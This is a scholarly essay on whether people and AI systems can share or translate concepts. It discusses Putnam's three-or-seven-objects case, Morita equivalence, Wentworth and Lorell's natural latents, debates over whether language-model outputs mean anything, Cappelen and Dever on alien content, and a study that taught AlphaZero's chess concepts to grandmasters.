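Rane and colleagues want communication with machines to be functionally equivalent to communication between people. They propose to study how much understanding people normally share and to make this the minimum for machines. For "apple", researchers could find out when children learn to recognise apples, when they learn how apples taste, and how many adults think of a red one first. For the diagnostic system, they could measure how often two doctors disagree. If two doctors also differed on about 50 patients in 1,000,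 the system's rate of disagreement would be no worse than a colleague's. But Rane and colleagues also want machines to make fewer mistakes that no person would make, so it would matter whether the doctors differed on the same 50 patients.

Rane and colleagues also want stronger evidence of shared concepts from a machine than from a person. Doctors can assume a lot about a colleague because they have similar bodies, experiences and ways of learning language. If a diagnosis of asthma puzzles a colleague, the doctor can explain that she means the kind that starts late in life. The researchers want AI systems to adjust in conversation too, but they doubt that the usual method of training on people's ratings is enough, because it rewards behaviour and nobody knows how it affects the underlying concepts. The doctor's corrections might change the system's labels for the 50 patients without changing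 how it groups them internally.

They argue that fluent English doesn't prove that a machine shares our concepts. The same worry applies to their own goal, functional equivalence, because it is also a standard for how well communication works. They expect shared concepts to produce it, but a system might achieve it in some other way. The doctor might not notice the difference until she met a patient unlike any she and the system had discussed.

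*Constituting What Counts*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, doesn't require people and AI systems to have matching categories. It argues that each builds a picture of the world from its own situation, and that these pictures don't automatically align. The argument draws on Edmund Husserl, Martin Heidegger and Hubert Dreyfus, philosophers who studied how the world appears to someone with a particular place and concerns in it. The proposed interface uses the distinction between endurants and perdurants from DOLCE, a formal ontology of very general categories. Endurants, such as patients, are wholly present whenever they exist, while perdurants, such as asthma attacks, unfold over time and have earlier and later parts. People would choose the endurants, and machines would infer the perdurants.

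The paper justifies this division on moral grounds. It argues that people should choose the objects because they are accountable for what happens and have a stake in it, and that the machine's reasoning should remain answerable to what they care about. It doesn't claim that machines can't identify objects.

In the hospital, the doctor would require the system's reports to be about patients, lungs and inhalers. The system would infer attacks, recoveries and gradual declines. It could report that a patient's breathing improved within two weeks of starting steroids, without calling the illness asthma or COPD. This would work well for the borderline patients, because the doctor could check the claim even if she disagreed with the system's categories.

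But the doctor and the system disagreed about how to group the patients, not about which patients there were, and a division between objects and processes doesn't obviously settle who should decide the grouping. The division might also hinder discoveries. Suppose the system found signs that some of the 50 borderline patients carried an unknown microbe. The microbe would be an endurant that nobody had put on the list. People could add it once they knew about it, but the system would first need a way to tell them about an object that the interface didn't yet let it mention.

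## Exact conditions for translating one ontology into another

Whether a doctor and a diagnostic system share enough concepts depends on the task. Logicians have studied a stricter standard, where we must be able to restate everything in one theory in the terms of another without loss, even if the two theories are about different things. They know fairly exactly when this is possible for theories written in logical notation. In September 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published comparable conditions for probabilistic models, which describe AI systems better than lists of axioms do.

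### Three objects or seven

In the 1980s, Hilary Putnam imagined a world that contains only three indivisible things: a, b and c. A speaker he calls "Carnap" says there are three objects. A "Polish logician" believes that any two objects make up a third, their sum, even if they are far apart. She counts seven objects: a, b, c, a+b, a+c, b+c and a+b+c. Putnam thought neither count was correct until we had chosen how to use the word "object". He called this view conceptual relativity.

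Carnap can translate everything the logician says about this world without accepting that sums exist. Wherever she uses one variable for a sum, he uses three variables for atoms. The triple (a, b, c) stands for a+b+c. He may repeat an atom, so (a, a, b) stands for a+b, and (a, a, a) stands for a alone.

Several triples can stand for the same sum. For example, (a, b, a) and (b, b, a) also stand for a+b. Carnap therefore translates "X is identical to Y" as "the triples for X and Y have the same members". He translates "X is part of Y" as "every member of X's triple is a member of Y's", or in symbols, with ∨ for "or":

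(x₁ = y₁ ∨ x₁ = y₂ ∨ x₁ = y₃) ∧ (x₂ = y₁ ∨ x₂ = y₂ ∨ x₂ = y₃) ∧ (x₃ = y₁ ∨ x₃ = y₂ ∨ x₃ = y₃)

There are 27 possible triples. Three stand for single atoms, 18 for sums of two atoms, and six for the sum of all three. If we count triples with the same members as one object, we get seven objects, as the logician does.

Suppose the logician says, "There are at least four things." Taken word for word, this contradicts Carnap, but he translates it as "There are four triples of atoms, no two of which have the same members." He accepts this because (a, a, a), (b, b, b), (c, c, c) and (a, a, b) are four such triples. The logician can translate Carnap more easily. She takes his "thing" to mean a thing with no smaller parts, and she agrees that there are three of those.

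The method works because Carnap knows how many atoms there are. In a world of 100 atoms, he would need 100 variables for each of the logician's. If their theories left the number open, no fixed number of variables would be enough, and she could say things that he couldn't, such as "Some critics admire only one another", which she could express by talking about a sum of critics. Their exact match therefore depends partly on how small Putnam's world is.

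### Definitional and Morita equivalence

Logicians call this kind of translation an interpretation of one theory in another. It keeps words like "not" and "and", replaces each predicate with a formula from the other theory, and follows fixed rules for the variables. It must turn every theorem of the first theory into a theorem of the second. An interpretation in one direction doesn't make two theories equivalent. For instance, we can interpret arithmetic in set theory, but set theory proves many things that ordinary arithmetic can't prove.

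Barrett and Halvorson (2015), in *Morita Equivalence*, compare several stricter standards. The best known is definitional equivalence. Two theories are definitionally equivalent if we can give them exactly the same consequences by adding only definitions. For example, we can state the theory of a linear order, such as the order of people in a queue, using either "<" or "≤". If we start with "<", we can define x ≤ y as "x < y or x = y". If we start with "≤", we can define x < y as "x ≤ y and x ≠ y". Once we add the missing definition to each theory, their consequences are the same.

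The added definitions have no new consequences in the old vocabulary, and anything we can express with the new symbols, we could already express without them. We can also test whether two theories are definitionally equivalent by comparing their models, the structures in which each theory is true, instead of their sentences. *Testing definitional equivalence of theories via automorphism groups* (Andréka, Madarász and Németi, 2022) proves that two theories in first-order logic are definitionally equivalent exactly when we can pair their models one to one in a way that preserves isomorphism (having the same structure) and ultraproducts (a standard way of combining many models into one).

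Carnap's theory and the logician's are not definitionally equivalent. The definitions used in definitional equivalence can add predicates and names but not objects, so a theory that combined the two theories would imply that there are exactly three things and also exactly seven.

Morita equivalence also allows definitions that add new sorts of object. We can define a new sort in four ways: by forming ordered pairs of existing objects, pooling two sorts into one, picking out the objects that satisfy some formula, or merging objects that a formula defines as equivalent.

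Two of these steps take us from atoms to sums. We start with three atoms, form pairs and then 27 triples, and merge the triples that have the same members, which leaves seven sums. To go from sums to atoms, we pick out the three sums that have no smaller parts. With a few more definitions on each side, both theories become the same theory of three atoms and seven sums, so the two original theories are Morita equivalent.

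Barrett and Halvorson prove that additions like these never increase what we can state in complete sentences. But to translate a remark about a particular new object, we need to know what stands for that object in the original ontology. For example, if the logician points and says, "That sum has two atoms", Carnap can't translate her until he knows which triple stands for the sum she means.

A weaker standard, categorical equivalence, looks only at how a theory's models relate to one another. It applies even to theories that nobody has written in formal logic, which includes most of physics. But Barrett and Halvorson give an example that shows it is too weak. In one theory, there is exactly one thing, and it may have any combination of infinitely many properties. The other theory adds the rule that if the thing has the first property, it has all the rest. This rule excludes possibilities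 that the first theory allows, and no added definitions would turn the two into the same theory. Yet they are categorically equivalent, because they have equally many models and no model of either bears the relevant relation to a different one.

Definitional and Morita equivalence don't have this fault, but they require theories stated in a formal language. The survey *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (2018) describes applying such standards to theories without a formal statement as an open problem. Neural networks are at least as hard a case, because they contain no sentences.

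Formal equivalence also doesn't show that two theories are about the same subject. *On Dualities and Equivalences Between Physical Theories* (2018) points out that these definitions ignore what the theories' words are intended to mean. A theory of "taller than" and a theory of "earlier than" could have the same axioms and so be definitionally equivalent, even though one is about people and the other about events. In Putnam's example, we know that both speakers are describing the same world only because he tells us.

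### Whether equivalent theories have the same ontology

By Quine's criterion, the logician's theory requires seven objects and Carnap's requires only three, although we can translate each theory into the other. LeBrun (2025) argues in *Equivalent Theories and Ontological Commitment* that such cases refute the criterion.

LeBrun's example is a pair of theories about space-time geometry, one with variables only for points and the other with variables only for lines. In the theory of points, we replace talk of a line with talk of two different points on it. In the theory of lines, we replace talk of a point with talk of two lines that cross there. Playfair's axiom, for example, states that if a point is not on a line, some line through the point is parallel to that line. In the theory of points, this becomes: if p, q and r are not in a straight line, there is a point s, different from p, such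 that no point in line with p and s is also in line with q and r. The two theories are Morita equivalent.

LeBrun argues that the following claims can't all be true:

1. Equivalent theories have the same ontological commitments.
2. A theory is committed to all and only the things it quantifies over.
3. Some equivalent theories quantify over different things.

The first claim is hard to give up, because equivalent theories should agree about everything, including what exists. LeBrun thinks the geometrical theories show that the third claim is true, and so rejects the second, Quine's criterion.

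This depends on what we count as equivalent. LeBrun assumes that two theories describe the physical world in the same way if they are Morita equivalent and make the same predictions, and acknowledges that this is controversial. A follower of Quine can insist on a stricter standard and deny that a theory of points is equivalent to a theory of lines. She can add that swapping sums for triples is a paraphrase, and that the point of a paraphrase is to change one's commitments. But William Alston's objection to paraphrases applies again. If the paraphrase works equally well in both directions, it gives us no reason to prefer the list with three objects to the list with seven. The objection is stronger here than for most paraphrases, because we can prove that the two theories are equivalent instead of assuming it.

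Eli Hirsch and Theodore Sider draw opposite conclusions from cases like Putnam's. In work from the early 2000s, Hirsch argued that many disputes about what exists are merely verbal. Carnap and the logician can each interpret the other's sentences so that they are true, so charity requires each to accept that the other speaks truly in their own language. In his view, they mean different things by "there is", and neither meaning is better suited to describing the world. He also held that objects aren't created by language, so the three atoms would be there whatever anyone said.

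Sider replied that one meaning of "there is" may fit the structure of the world better than the others, much as Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others. Two languages can be translatable into each other without being equally good. Suppose someone uses Goodman's "grue", which applies to things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise, and a matching word with the colors swapped. She can translate everything we say about green and blue things, but most people think her words group things badly. If Sider is right, the question of whether there are three objects or seven has a correct answer, even if the two speakers can translate each other perfectly.

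The existence of a translation doesn't settle the dispute between Hirsch and Sider, because both accept that there is one. But people can communicate without settling it. Carnap and the logician can tell each other everything they know about the atoms, as long as neither assumes that the other means the same thing by "there are". The same would be true of a person and a machine that counted objects differently.

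### Conceptual relativity and realism

Putnam drew a bolder conclusion than Hirsch. He wrote that we "cut up the world into objects" by introducing a scheme of description (quoted in Thompson 1991, *Is Internal Realism a Philosophy of Scheme and Content?*). He was arguing against metaphysical realism, which he described as the view that the world consists of a fixed totality of mind-independent objects and has exactly one true and complete description.

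Thompson repeats Ian Hacking's observation that this description combines two ideas: that the objects in the world are independent of our minds, and that they form a fixed totality. Neither idea implies the other. Perhaps the world itself allows several true descriptions. Barrett and Halvorson (2016), in *From Geometry to Conceptual Relativity*, reach a similar conclusion about geometries of points and lines, an example that both Putnam and Goodman had used. They show precisely how the two geometries are equivalent but deny that this undermines metaphysical realism. This seems right, because even if a theory of points and a theory of lines describe the same space equally well, it doesn't follow that the space depends on how we describe it.

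Thompson also thinks Putnam is vulnerable to Davidson's argument. Putnam accepted that an interpreter must attribute shared concepts to other speakers. But then everyone we can interpret has the same scheme, so it is unclear what talk of a scheme adds. Coleman (2010), in *On the very good idea of a conceptual scheme*, replies that Davidson's argument is about natural languages such as English, while Putnam's examples involve what Coleman calls "optional languages". Carnap and the logician could both speak English and choose different ways of counting for a particular purpose.

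This defence works, but it makes conceptual relativity much less radical. Davidson required different schemes to belong to languages that nobody can translate into each other. The logician's language can be translated into Carnap's, so by Davidson's test the two share a scheme. Putnam's example shows that two speakers can list different objects and still translate what the other says, but it gives us no reason to expect an ontology that we couldn't understand.

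### Two models that make the same predictions

A neural network has no axioms to compare. Wentworth and Lorell instead describe each agent by a probabilistic model, which assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, both predict a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂, and assign the same probability to every possible combination. Each also uses a latent variable, a quantity they don't observe, to explain how the observations are related. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers.

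Wentworth and Lorell's answer depends on two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once we know the latent variable Λ, neither observation tells us anything more about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** We can work out Λ from either observation alone. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A natural latent satisfies both. The temperature of a gas is an example, at least approximately. Suppose X₁ and X₂ describe the molecules in two well-separated regions of a container of gas that has settled to an even temperature. We can estimate the temperature very precisely from either region. Once we know it, learning the details of one region gives us almost no information about the details of the other.

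Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent variable that satisfies mediation determines every latent variable that satisfies redundancy. They use diagrams, but the exact case can also be proved briefly in words. Suppose Bob's latent variable satisfies mediation and Alice's satisfies redundancy. Once we fix the value of Bob's variable, the two observations are independent, so anything we calculate from X₁ is independent of anything we calculate from X₂. But we can calculate Alice's variable from either one, so it must be independent of itself, which is possible only if it has a single value. If it could still be heads or tails, for example, we could calculate it from X₁ and know what we would get from X₂. So each value of Bob's variable determines the value of Alice's.

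If Alice's latent variable is natural, it is a function of any latent variable Bob might use, as long as his satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. They assume that Alice's variable satisfies mediation and must be a function of any such variable Bob chooses. Bob could choose the first observation, X₁, which satisfies mediation trivially because once we know X₁, the second observation, X₂, provides no further information about it. He could equally choose X₂. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. So among variables that satisfy mediation, only natural latents guarantee a translation.

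### An approximate case

Few latent variables satisfy these conditions exactly, but Wentworth and Lorell show that small errors in the conditions lead to only small errors in the result. They measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss before the outcome is known.

In their example, Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times and notes the median result (in effect, whether most flips were heads or tails), then does the same with another 1,000 flips. She initially considers every possible bias equally likely. The coin's bias satisfies mediation exactly, because once she knows the bias, the first batch of flips tells her nothing more about the second.

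The median of the first batch nearly satisfies redundancy. Carol can calculate it from the first batch and can usually guess it from the second, since both batches normally have the same median. The medians differ mostly when the coin is close to fair. On average, the second batch leaves her with 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. According to the theorem, someone who knew the coin's bias would have at most twice that uncertainty, about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell add that a more careful calculation halves this limit.

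The example also shows that translation can work in only one direction. The bias nearly determines the median, but coins that land heads 60 and 90 per cent of the time both produce mostly heads, so the median doesn't determine the bias. If Alice's concept is the median and Bob's is the bias, we can express hers in terms of his but not the reverse. When both latent variables are natural, each is a function of the other, so translation works both ways.

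### Two bits that usually agree

It is easy to construct a case in which the guarantee fails. Suppose each observation is a single bit, 0 or 1, and the two bits agree 80 per cent of the time. These are the probabilities of the four combinations:

| | Second bit is 0 | Second bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **First bit is 0** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **First bit is 1** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Alice uses the first bit as her latent variable. In her model, a fair coin toss sets the first bit, and the second copies it with a 20 per cent chance of error. Bob uses the second bit, and in his model the first bit is the unreliable copy. Both latent variables satisfy mediation, and both models give exactly the probabilities in the table. But neither latent variable is a function of the other. Someone who knows Bob's value will guess Alice's correctly only 80 per cent of the time. The remaining uncertainty is −0.8 log₂ 0.8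 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72 bits, out of the one bit that each variable has to begin with.

No other choice would have helped Alice, because this pair of observations has no exact natural latent. Redundancy requires a quantity she can calculate from either bit with the same result. All four combinations of bits are possible, so her result for each value of the first bit must match her results for both values of the second. The quantity must therefore be constant, and a constant can't explain why the bits usually agree.

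Someone else could propose a hidden third bit that each observed bit copies correctly about 89 per cent of the time. This model also gives the probabilities in the table, because both copies are right or both are wrong 80 per cent of the time. No further observations of the two bits would separate the three models, but an experiment might. If Alice and Bob think of their models as describing causes, Alice will expect the second bit to follow when somebody forces the first bit to be 1, and Bob won't.

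Suppose each observation contained 11 separate copies of the hidden bit instead of one, each still correct about 89 per cent of the time. A majority vote among the copies in either observation would recover the hidden bit more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The hidden bit would then be very close to a natural latent, and any other latent variable that satisfied mediation would nearly determine it. Redundancy like this may be why people and machines agree so easily about ordinary objects. A dog has many visible signs, and almost any few of them are enough to recognise it. Concepts that depend on a few unreliable signs, as some diagnoses do, are more like the original pair of bits.

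### What the theorems assume

The theorems require Alice and Bob to assign the same probabilities to some pair of observations that involves the concept in question, but not to everything they could observe. A person and an AI system often don't meet even this condition, because one may predict much better than the other or they may receive different information. The doctor who diagnosed asthma, for example, relied on the patients' history, while the diagnostic system relied on blood tests.

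Alice and Bob also have to divide their observations in the same way, and the choice of division can determine whether a natural latent exists. Wentworth and Lorell consider 1,000 rolls of a die with an unknown bias. A single roll reveals almost nothing about the bias, so they recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observation and the last 500 as another. Either half then gives a good estimate of the bias. This works because both agents already recognise separate rolls and their order. The theorems assume a small shared ontology of observations and show when the agents must share more.

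Bob's latent variable must also account for the whole connection between the two observations, which much of what happens inside a neural network doesn't do. Suppose we cut each photograph of a wolf in half and treat the halves as two observations. The wolf classifier's category, snow or a pale background, explains only a little of what the halves have in common and leaves out the animal, the light and everything else that appears in both. The theorems therefore don't imply that the classifier has a category for wolves, and in fact it has none.

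The most important limitation is that Alice's latent variable can be a function of Bob's even if Bob has no such concept. Suppose a dog is visible throughout a film, so that a viewer could tell from either half that the film contains a dog. A video recorder that stores the first half meets the mediation condition trivially, as Bob did when he used X₁. Whether the film contains a dog is then a function of the recorder's contents, but working it out from the recording requires someone who can already recognise dogs. The theorem guarantees that the information is there, not that the system uses it or that anyone could extract it easily. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge a related difficulty, which is that the agents still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which natural latents.

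They also suggest why we might find more than this in practice. A system with limited capacity has a reason to keep only what it needs to predict one observation from another, and a natural latent is the least information that is enough for this. The argument is plausible and would exclude the video recorder, but it is informal and not one of the theorems. The paper doesn't test it on an AI system, and independent tests of the theory still seem to be lacking. Researchers could take a pattern of activity inside a network and check whether they can predict it from each half of the input alone, and whether it accounts for what the two halves have in common.

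The theorems also leave Quine's doubts about reference unresolved, because how much information one variable gives about another doesn't settle what either refers to. If Alice's variable is 1 when Bob's is 0, and 0 when Bob's is 1, each determines the other, so they are equivalent under the theorems. The same would be true if Bob's variable stood for the proxies of whatever Alice's stands for.

### When agents care about different things

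Alice and Bob are trying to predict the same two observations, whereas Takahashi's theoretical paper *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) considers agents who observe the same events but try to find out different things about them. In a public controversy, for example, one person sees a safety risk, another a civil-rights issue and another an economic opportunity. Takahashi argues that people notice only what they can represent well enough to predict, evaluate or act on, and that limits on attention, memory and experience make these representations differ.

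Takahashi describes this as a problem of non-identifiability, a term from statistics for cases where the data fit more than one model. The paper proposes converting between models rather than finding the one correct model. Its "alignment maps" convert one agent's representations into a form another can use, and "transformation loss" is what is lost in the conversion. Agents are aligned in this sense if each can process what the other represents, even if they still disagree. An AI system could help by making the losses explicit.

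In these terms, Quine's indeterminacy resembles non-identifiability, because several models fit all the evidence. Kuhn's incommensurability resembles a map that covers only part of an ontology or loses some information. The pair of bits is a simple example of such a loss, since translating Bob's variable into Alice's leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty.

The comparison with Kuhn lets us ask how much a translation loses, not only whether one exists. But measuring the loss in bits doesn't show whether the lost information matters. A translation between the doctor's categories and the diagnostic system's could lose very little information on average and still lose the distinction needed to tell that an inhaler is unsafe.

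The comparison with Quine is less exact. When statisticians say that data don't identify a model, they usually assume that one model is correct and that the data can't show which. Quine thought that if all the evidence left several translations open, there was no further fact about which was correct. Some of the differences Takahashi describes come from limited data and attention, so more evidence could reduce them.

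## AI concepts that have no human equivalent

A diagnostic system might sort patients by a feature that doctors have no words to describe. The system would then represent alien content, a meaning that no human word or combination of words now expresses. Whether people could learn such a meaning depends on whether AI systems mean anything at all, even when they write ordinary English.

### Whether the outputs mean anything

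Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that the words language models produce have no literal meaning. They hold that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

In an example from Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She believes it is an animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, because she meant the animal. Her intention seems to settle which "bat" she used, even though all her listeners would take it the other way. They extend the point to every word. "Boot" means footwear in Canada but can mean the luggage space of a car in Britain, and any string of letters could belong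 to countless possible languages. A speaker therefore has to latch on to one set of conventions before her words mean anything. She needn't do this consciously; it is enough that Sita's thought about the animal explains why she says "bat".

They argue that a language model has nothing that could play this part. It works on numbered chunks of text that often don't match whole words, and the same kind of network can process images or proteins, so nothing marks its numbers as standing for language. They also say that a model encodes "bat" the same way whether the word means the animal or the club. This is true only of the list of numbers the model starts with. Later layers adjust the list to the surrounding words, so the internal state for "bat" differs after "vampire" and after "baseball". This doesn't show that a model intends anything, but it removes one reason to think that a model couldn't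 distinguish the two meanings.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain how people could learn so much from AI outputs even if the outputs are meaningless. They compare the outputs to an ant's trail that happens to look like an English sentence. A reader can pretend that a competent speaker wrote the sentence. They call what she then reads into it "ersatz meaning".

Externalists reply that facts outside a speaker's head can determine what her words refer to. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen imagine that Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which was in fact proved by Gödel. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, although she has no other beliefs about him, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Language models also get their words from a community of speakers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy must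 intend to use the name as the others do. In an example of Kripke's, someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark no longer uses it to refer to the emperor. But this example shows only that a new intention can break the link with earlier use, not that keeping the link requires an intention. A model that continues a text about Peano hasn't given his name to something else.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, maps the wider debate by distinguishing inferential meaning, which consists of a word's relations to other words, from referential meaning, which connects it with things in the world. He finds five standard positions:

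- Language models have neither kind of meaning.
- They have inferential meaning only.
- They also refer to things, because their internal organisation of concepts resembles the structure of the world.
- They also refer to things, because their words belong to a chain of use that leads back to those things.
- Only chatbots refer to things, because people have given them feedback in conversation.

Søgaard rejects the idea that chatbots have a special status. Suppose a model already converses so well that training on feedback changes none of its weights. The models before and after training would be identical, but on this view only the chatbot would understand language. He also doubts that chains of use are enough for reference. Two models might learn from the same text to complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it connects slamming with doors and the other because it connects Benny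 with doors. The first seems to understand better, even though their words have the same sources. He concludes that internal structure and external causes both contribute to reference. His example is more convincing about understanding than about reference, since Lucy refers to Peano despite understanding very little about him.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, agree that chatbots probably lack the intentions that philosophers of language usually require, but they think meaning doesn't require them. They imagine a doctor who accidentally sends a nurse a text meant for his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm". If the nurse tests a patient at four, she can fairly say she followed his instructions. The message had a public meaning that he didn't intend. The example doesn't quite settle the case of chatbots, because the doctor did intend to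 write English to somebody, but it suggests that Sita's thoughts may not decide what her sentence means.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes like these to deep disagreements about language and cognition, so a new experiment is unlikely to end them. The outcome matters less for translation than one might expect. If English conventions give a model's sentence its meaning, that meaning is the ordinary English one, whatever categories the model uses internally. But a system that flashes a red light for certain patients has no such conventions, so if the light means something, its meaning must come from somewhere else.

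### Alien content and alien metasemantics

Cappelen and Dever imagine a community where people have begun to die younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give a data-mining system medical records, weather patterns, court rulings, social media posts and traffic data. The system identifies a crucial factor in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be a disease that nobody had named, or it might be a cause that cuts across categories such as "disease" and "violence", so that people would struggle to say even what sort of thing it was.

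In this case people at least know that the system is sorting things into those that have the factor and those that don't. They might learn the category from examples, or find a similar one of their own. They lack that starting point in Cappelen and Dever's second example, in which a system that makes maps is free to redesign its methods. It adopts projections that people find unnatural, mixes distances in space with distances in time and political relations, and uses symbols whose meaning depends on all the other symbols. Eventually nobody can read its maps. The maps may have no parts that work like names or predicates, so people can't assume that the system is applying an unfamiliar predicate to familiar objects.

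The possibility also applies to systems that write English. When a program prints "Lucie is high risk", the words might mean something other than what they mean in English, and Cappelen and Dever think ruling this out requires a theory of meaning.

Such a theory belongs to metasemantics, the account of what makes a word or state mean what it does. Human metasemantics might involve speakers' intentions, social conventions or the causal history of a name. Cappelen and Dever argue that these are contingent facts about people. If we had never cared where a name came from, for example, its history wouldn't determine what it refers to. An AI system's metasemantics could therefore be alien. They suggest that what an early language model meant by "snow is white" might depend partly on how Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, selected and stored its training text. An alien metasemantics could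 still give a word a familiar meaning, and a familiar metasemantics could give it an alien one.

This freedom threatens to let anything mean anything. Alex could claim that his pet rock is telling him it's snowing, because for rocks the position of quartz crystals determines what they say. Cappelen and Dever reply that a mechanism determines meaning only if what it assigns can serve the purposes that meanings serve, such as explaining action or letting us assess whether someone reasoned well. They call this further level of explanation meta-metasemantics. By analogy, people who barter and have no banks could still have a recession, which might consist in changes to their bartering. It couldn't consist in everyone needing a haircut, because that has nothing to do with economic growth. By the same test, if a system guides the global economy, the contents of its outputs might be probabilities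 over strategies for playing certain games. Counting these as contents would make sense if they helped us assess how well the system was guiding the economy.

This test also helps with the maps, because a person can't tell an unreadable map from a meaningless pattern. If delivery robots that use the pattern find their way and robots without it get lost, the pattern functions at least partly as a map. If nothing uses it successfully, there is no reason to call it a map.

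Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, add tentative evidence from a real system. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe what activates individual units in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. The best description of one unit was "truth, skin, or sun", and only a small fraction of the descriptions captured much of what a unit did. The list might reflect a category that people lack, but a single unit can also respond to several unrelated human concepts, as Cappelen and Dever acknowledge. A poor description of one unit therefore shows very little about the concepts of the whole model.

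### Bridging and integration

If a system has alien content, nobody can translate it, because a translation has to preserve meaning. Cappelen and Dever propose two substitutes. The first, bridging, is to find a human content that corresponds to the alien one. Sometimes a similar content is enough, or one that captures part of the original, as a description captures some of what a painting shows.

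The harder cases require matching contents of different types. Someone who says "ouch" expresses pain without stating anything true or false, but a listener can still map the cry to the statement "I am in pain". The two don't mean the same thing, but they support many of the same responses, such as fetching a bandage. To map a machine's contents in this way, people would have to know what those contents are for. A reader of the alien maps, for example, might pair each map with the instruction "go this way", which would be enough for a journey but wouldn't help the reader work out what else the map recorded.

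The other remedy, integration, is to acquire the alien content. People would join in the system's use of a term until the term was theirs too. Cappelen and Dever explain why it isn't enough to introduce a word, say "gloobish", for whatever the system picks out when its red light flashes. Someone who knows no Greek can stipulate that "iliadic" means whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean in Greek, and then use it in a sentence, but she learns no more than she would by quoting the Greek.

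A doctor who calls a patient gloobish on these terms is reporting only that the light flashed. She can't tell whether the next patient is gloobish if the system is switched off, and she can't say what else to expect of a gloobish patient. The word still has some use because she could collect records of gloobish patients and look for what they have in common, but the understanding would come from that research.

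The stipulation fails because it makes the system part of the word's meaning. In what Cappelen and Dever call metasemantic deference, the system only helps to determine the meaning. If the light tracks property P, then "gloobish" means P, just as a child's "elm" can refer to elms because she relies on people who know the trees. It is unclear whether people can defer to a machine in this way, since deferring may involve respecting someone's knowledge, and machines may have none. Spending time with the system might be enough for integration if its terms get their meaning from causal contact with other users, but integration may be impossible if they get it from conventions of trust and truthfulness, because a machine may be unable to take part in those.

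Even if people could refer to an AI system's category by deferring to the system, they might still understand little of it. A child can use the word "elm" to refer to elms without being able to tell an elm from a beech. To grasp the category as the system does, people would also have to learn to apply it and draw conclusions from it.

### Cappelen and Dever's change of mind

Cappelen and Dever seem to have changed their view on whether a machine can know anything. In the 2024 paper, they doubted that familiar AI systems had beliefs or desires. In the 2025 book, they tentatively defend their "Whole Hog Thesis", the claim that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that knows, believes, desires and intends. They set consciousness aside.

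Cappelen and Dever start from the observation that ChatGPT answers questions, makes suggestions and corrects its mistakes. They then argue that anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows something believes it. They also argue that answering is an action, that actions involve intentions, and that intentions involve goals. They don't claim that these connections are necessary truths, only that each is a reasonable step from good evidence. A critic can reply that ChatGPT "answers" only in the loose sense in which a thermostat "decides" to turn on the heating. A critic can also accept that ChatGPT answers questions but deny that this is as good evidence of intentions in a machine as it is in a person, since people have learnt from experience with one another that answering and intending go together.

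The book's chapter on alien content nevertheless repeats the 2024 passage, including the claim that familiar AI systems have "nothing like desires". That is hard to reconcile with the book's claim that ChatGPT has desires, even if ChatGPT could also have an alien kind of mind in addition to one much like ours, as the book says. If the Whole Hog Thesis is right, Cappelen and Dever lose their main reason for doubting that Davidson's method of interpretation applies to chatbots, and one of their worries about deferring to machines. Their other reason for doubt would remain, because a system with beliefs might still sort things in a way that matches no human category.

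### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (PNAS, 2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that chess players lacked and tried to teach them to four leading grandmasters.

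AlphaZero considers many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers looked for weighted combinations of its internal numbers that were higher along the continuation it preferred than along worse ones it had considered. They treated each combination as a candidate concept and applied two filters. The first tested whether the concept could be taught to another network. The researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept and checked whether it then chose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions. The second tested for novelty. They compared the internal patterns from AlphaZero's own games with those from human games, and kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than those from human games.

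Each grandmaster chose moves in 12 or 16 positions, studied a similar number along with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and then chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often in the last round than in the first. The gains ranged from 6 percentage points, or one more position out of 16, to 42 percentage points.

The players learnt the concepts from examples, without names or definitions, which is how Cappelen and Dever thought people might acquire an unfamiliar category. Applying a concept to new positions is also more than anyone could do with "gloobish". But the study had only four players and no comparison group that practised on other positions, so some of the improvement could have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. A grandmaster who chose the same move as AlphaZero also may not have had the same reason for it.

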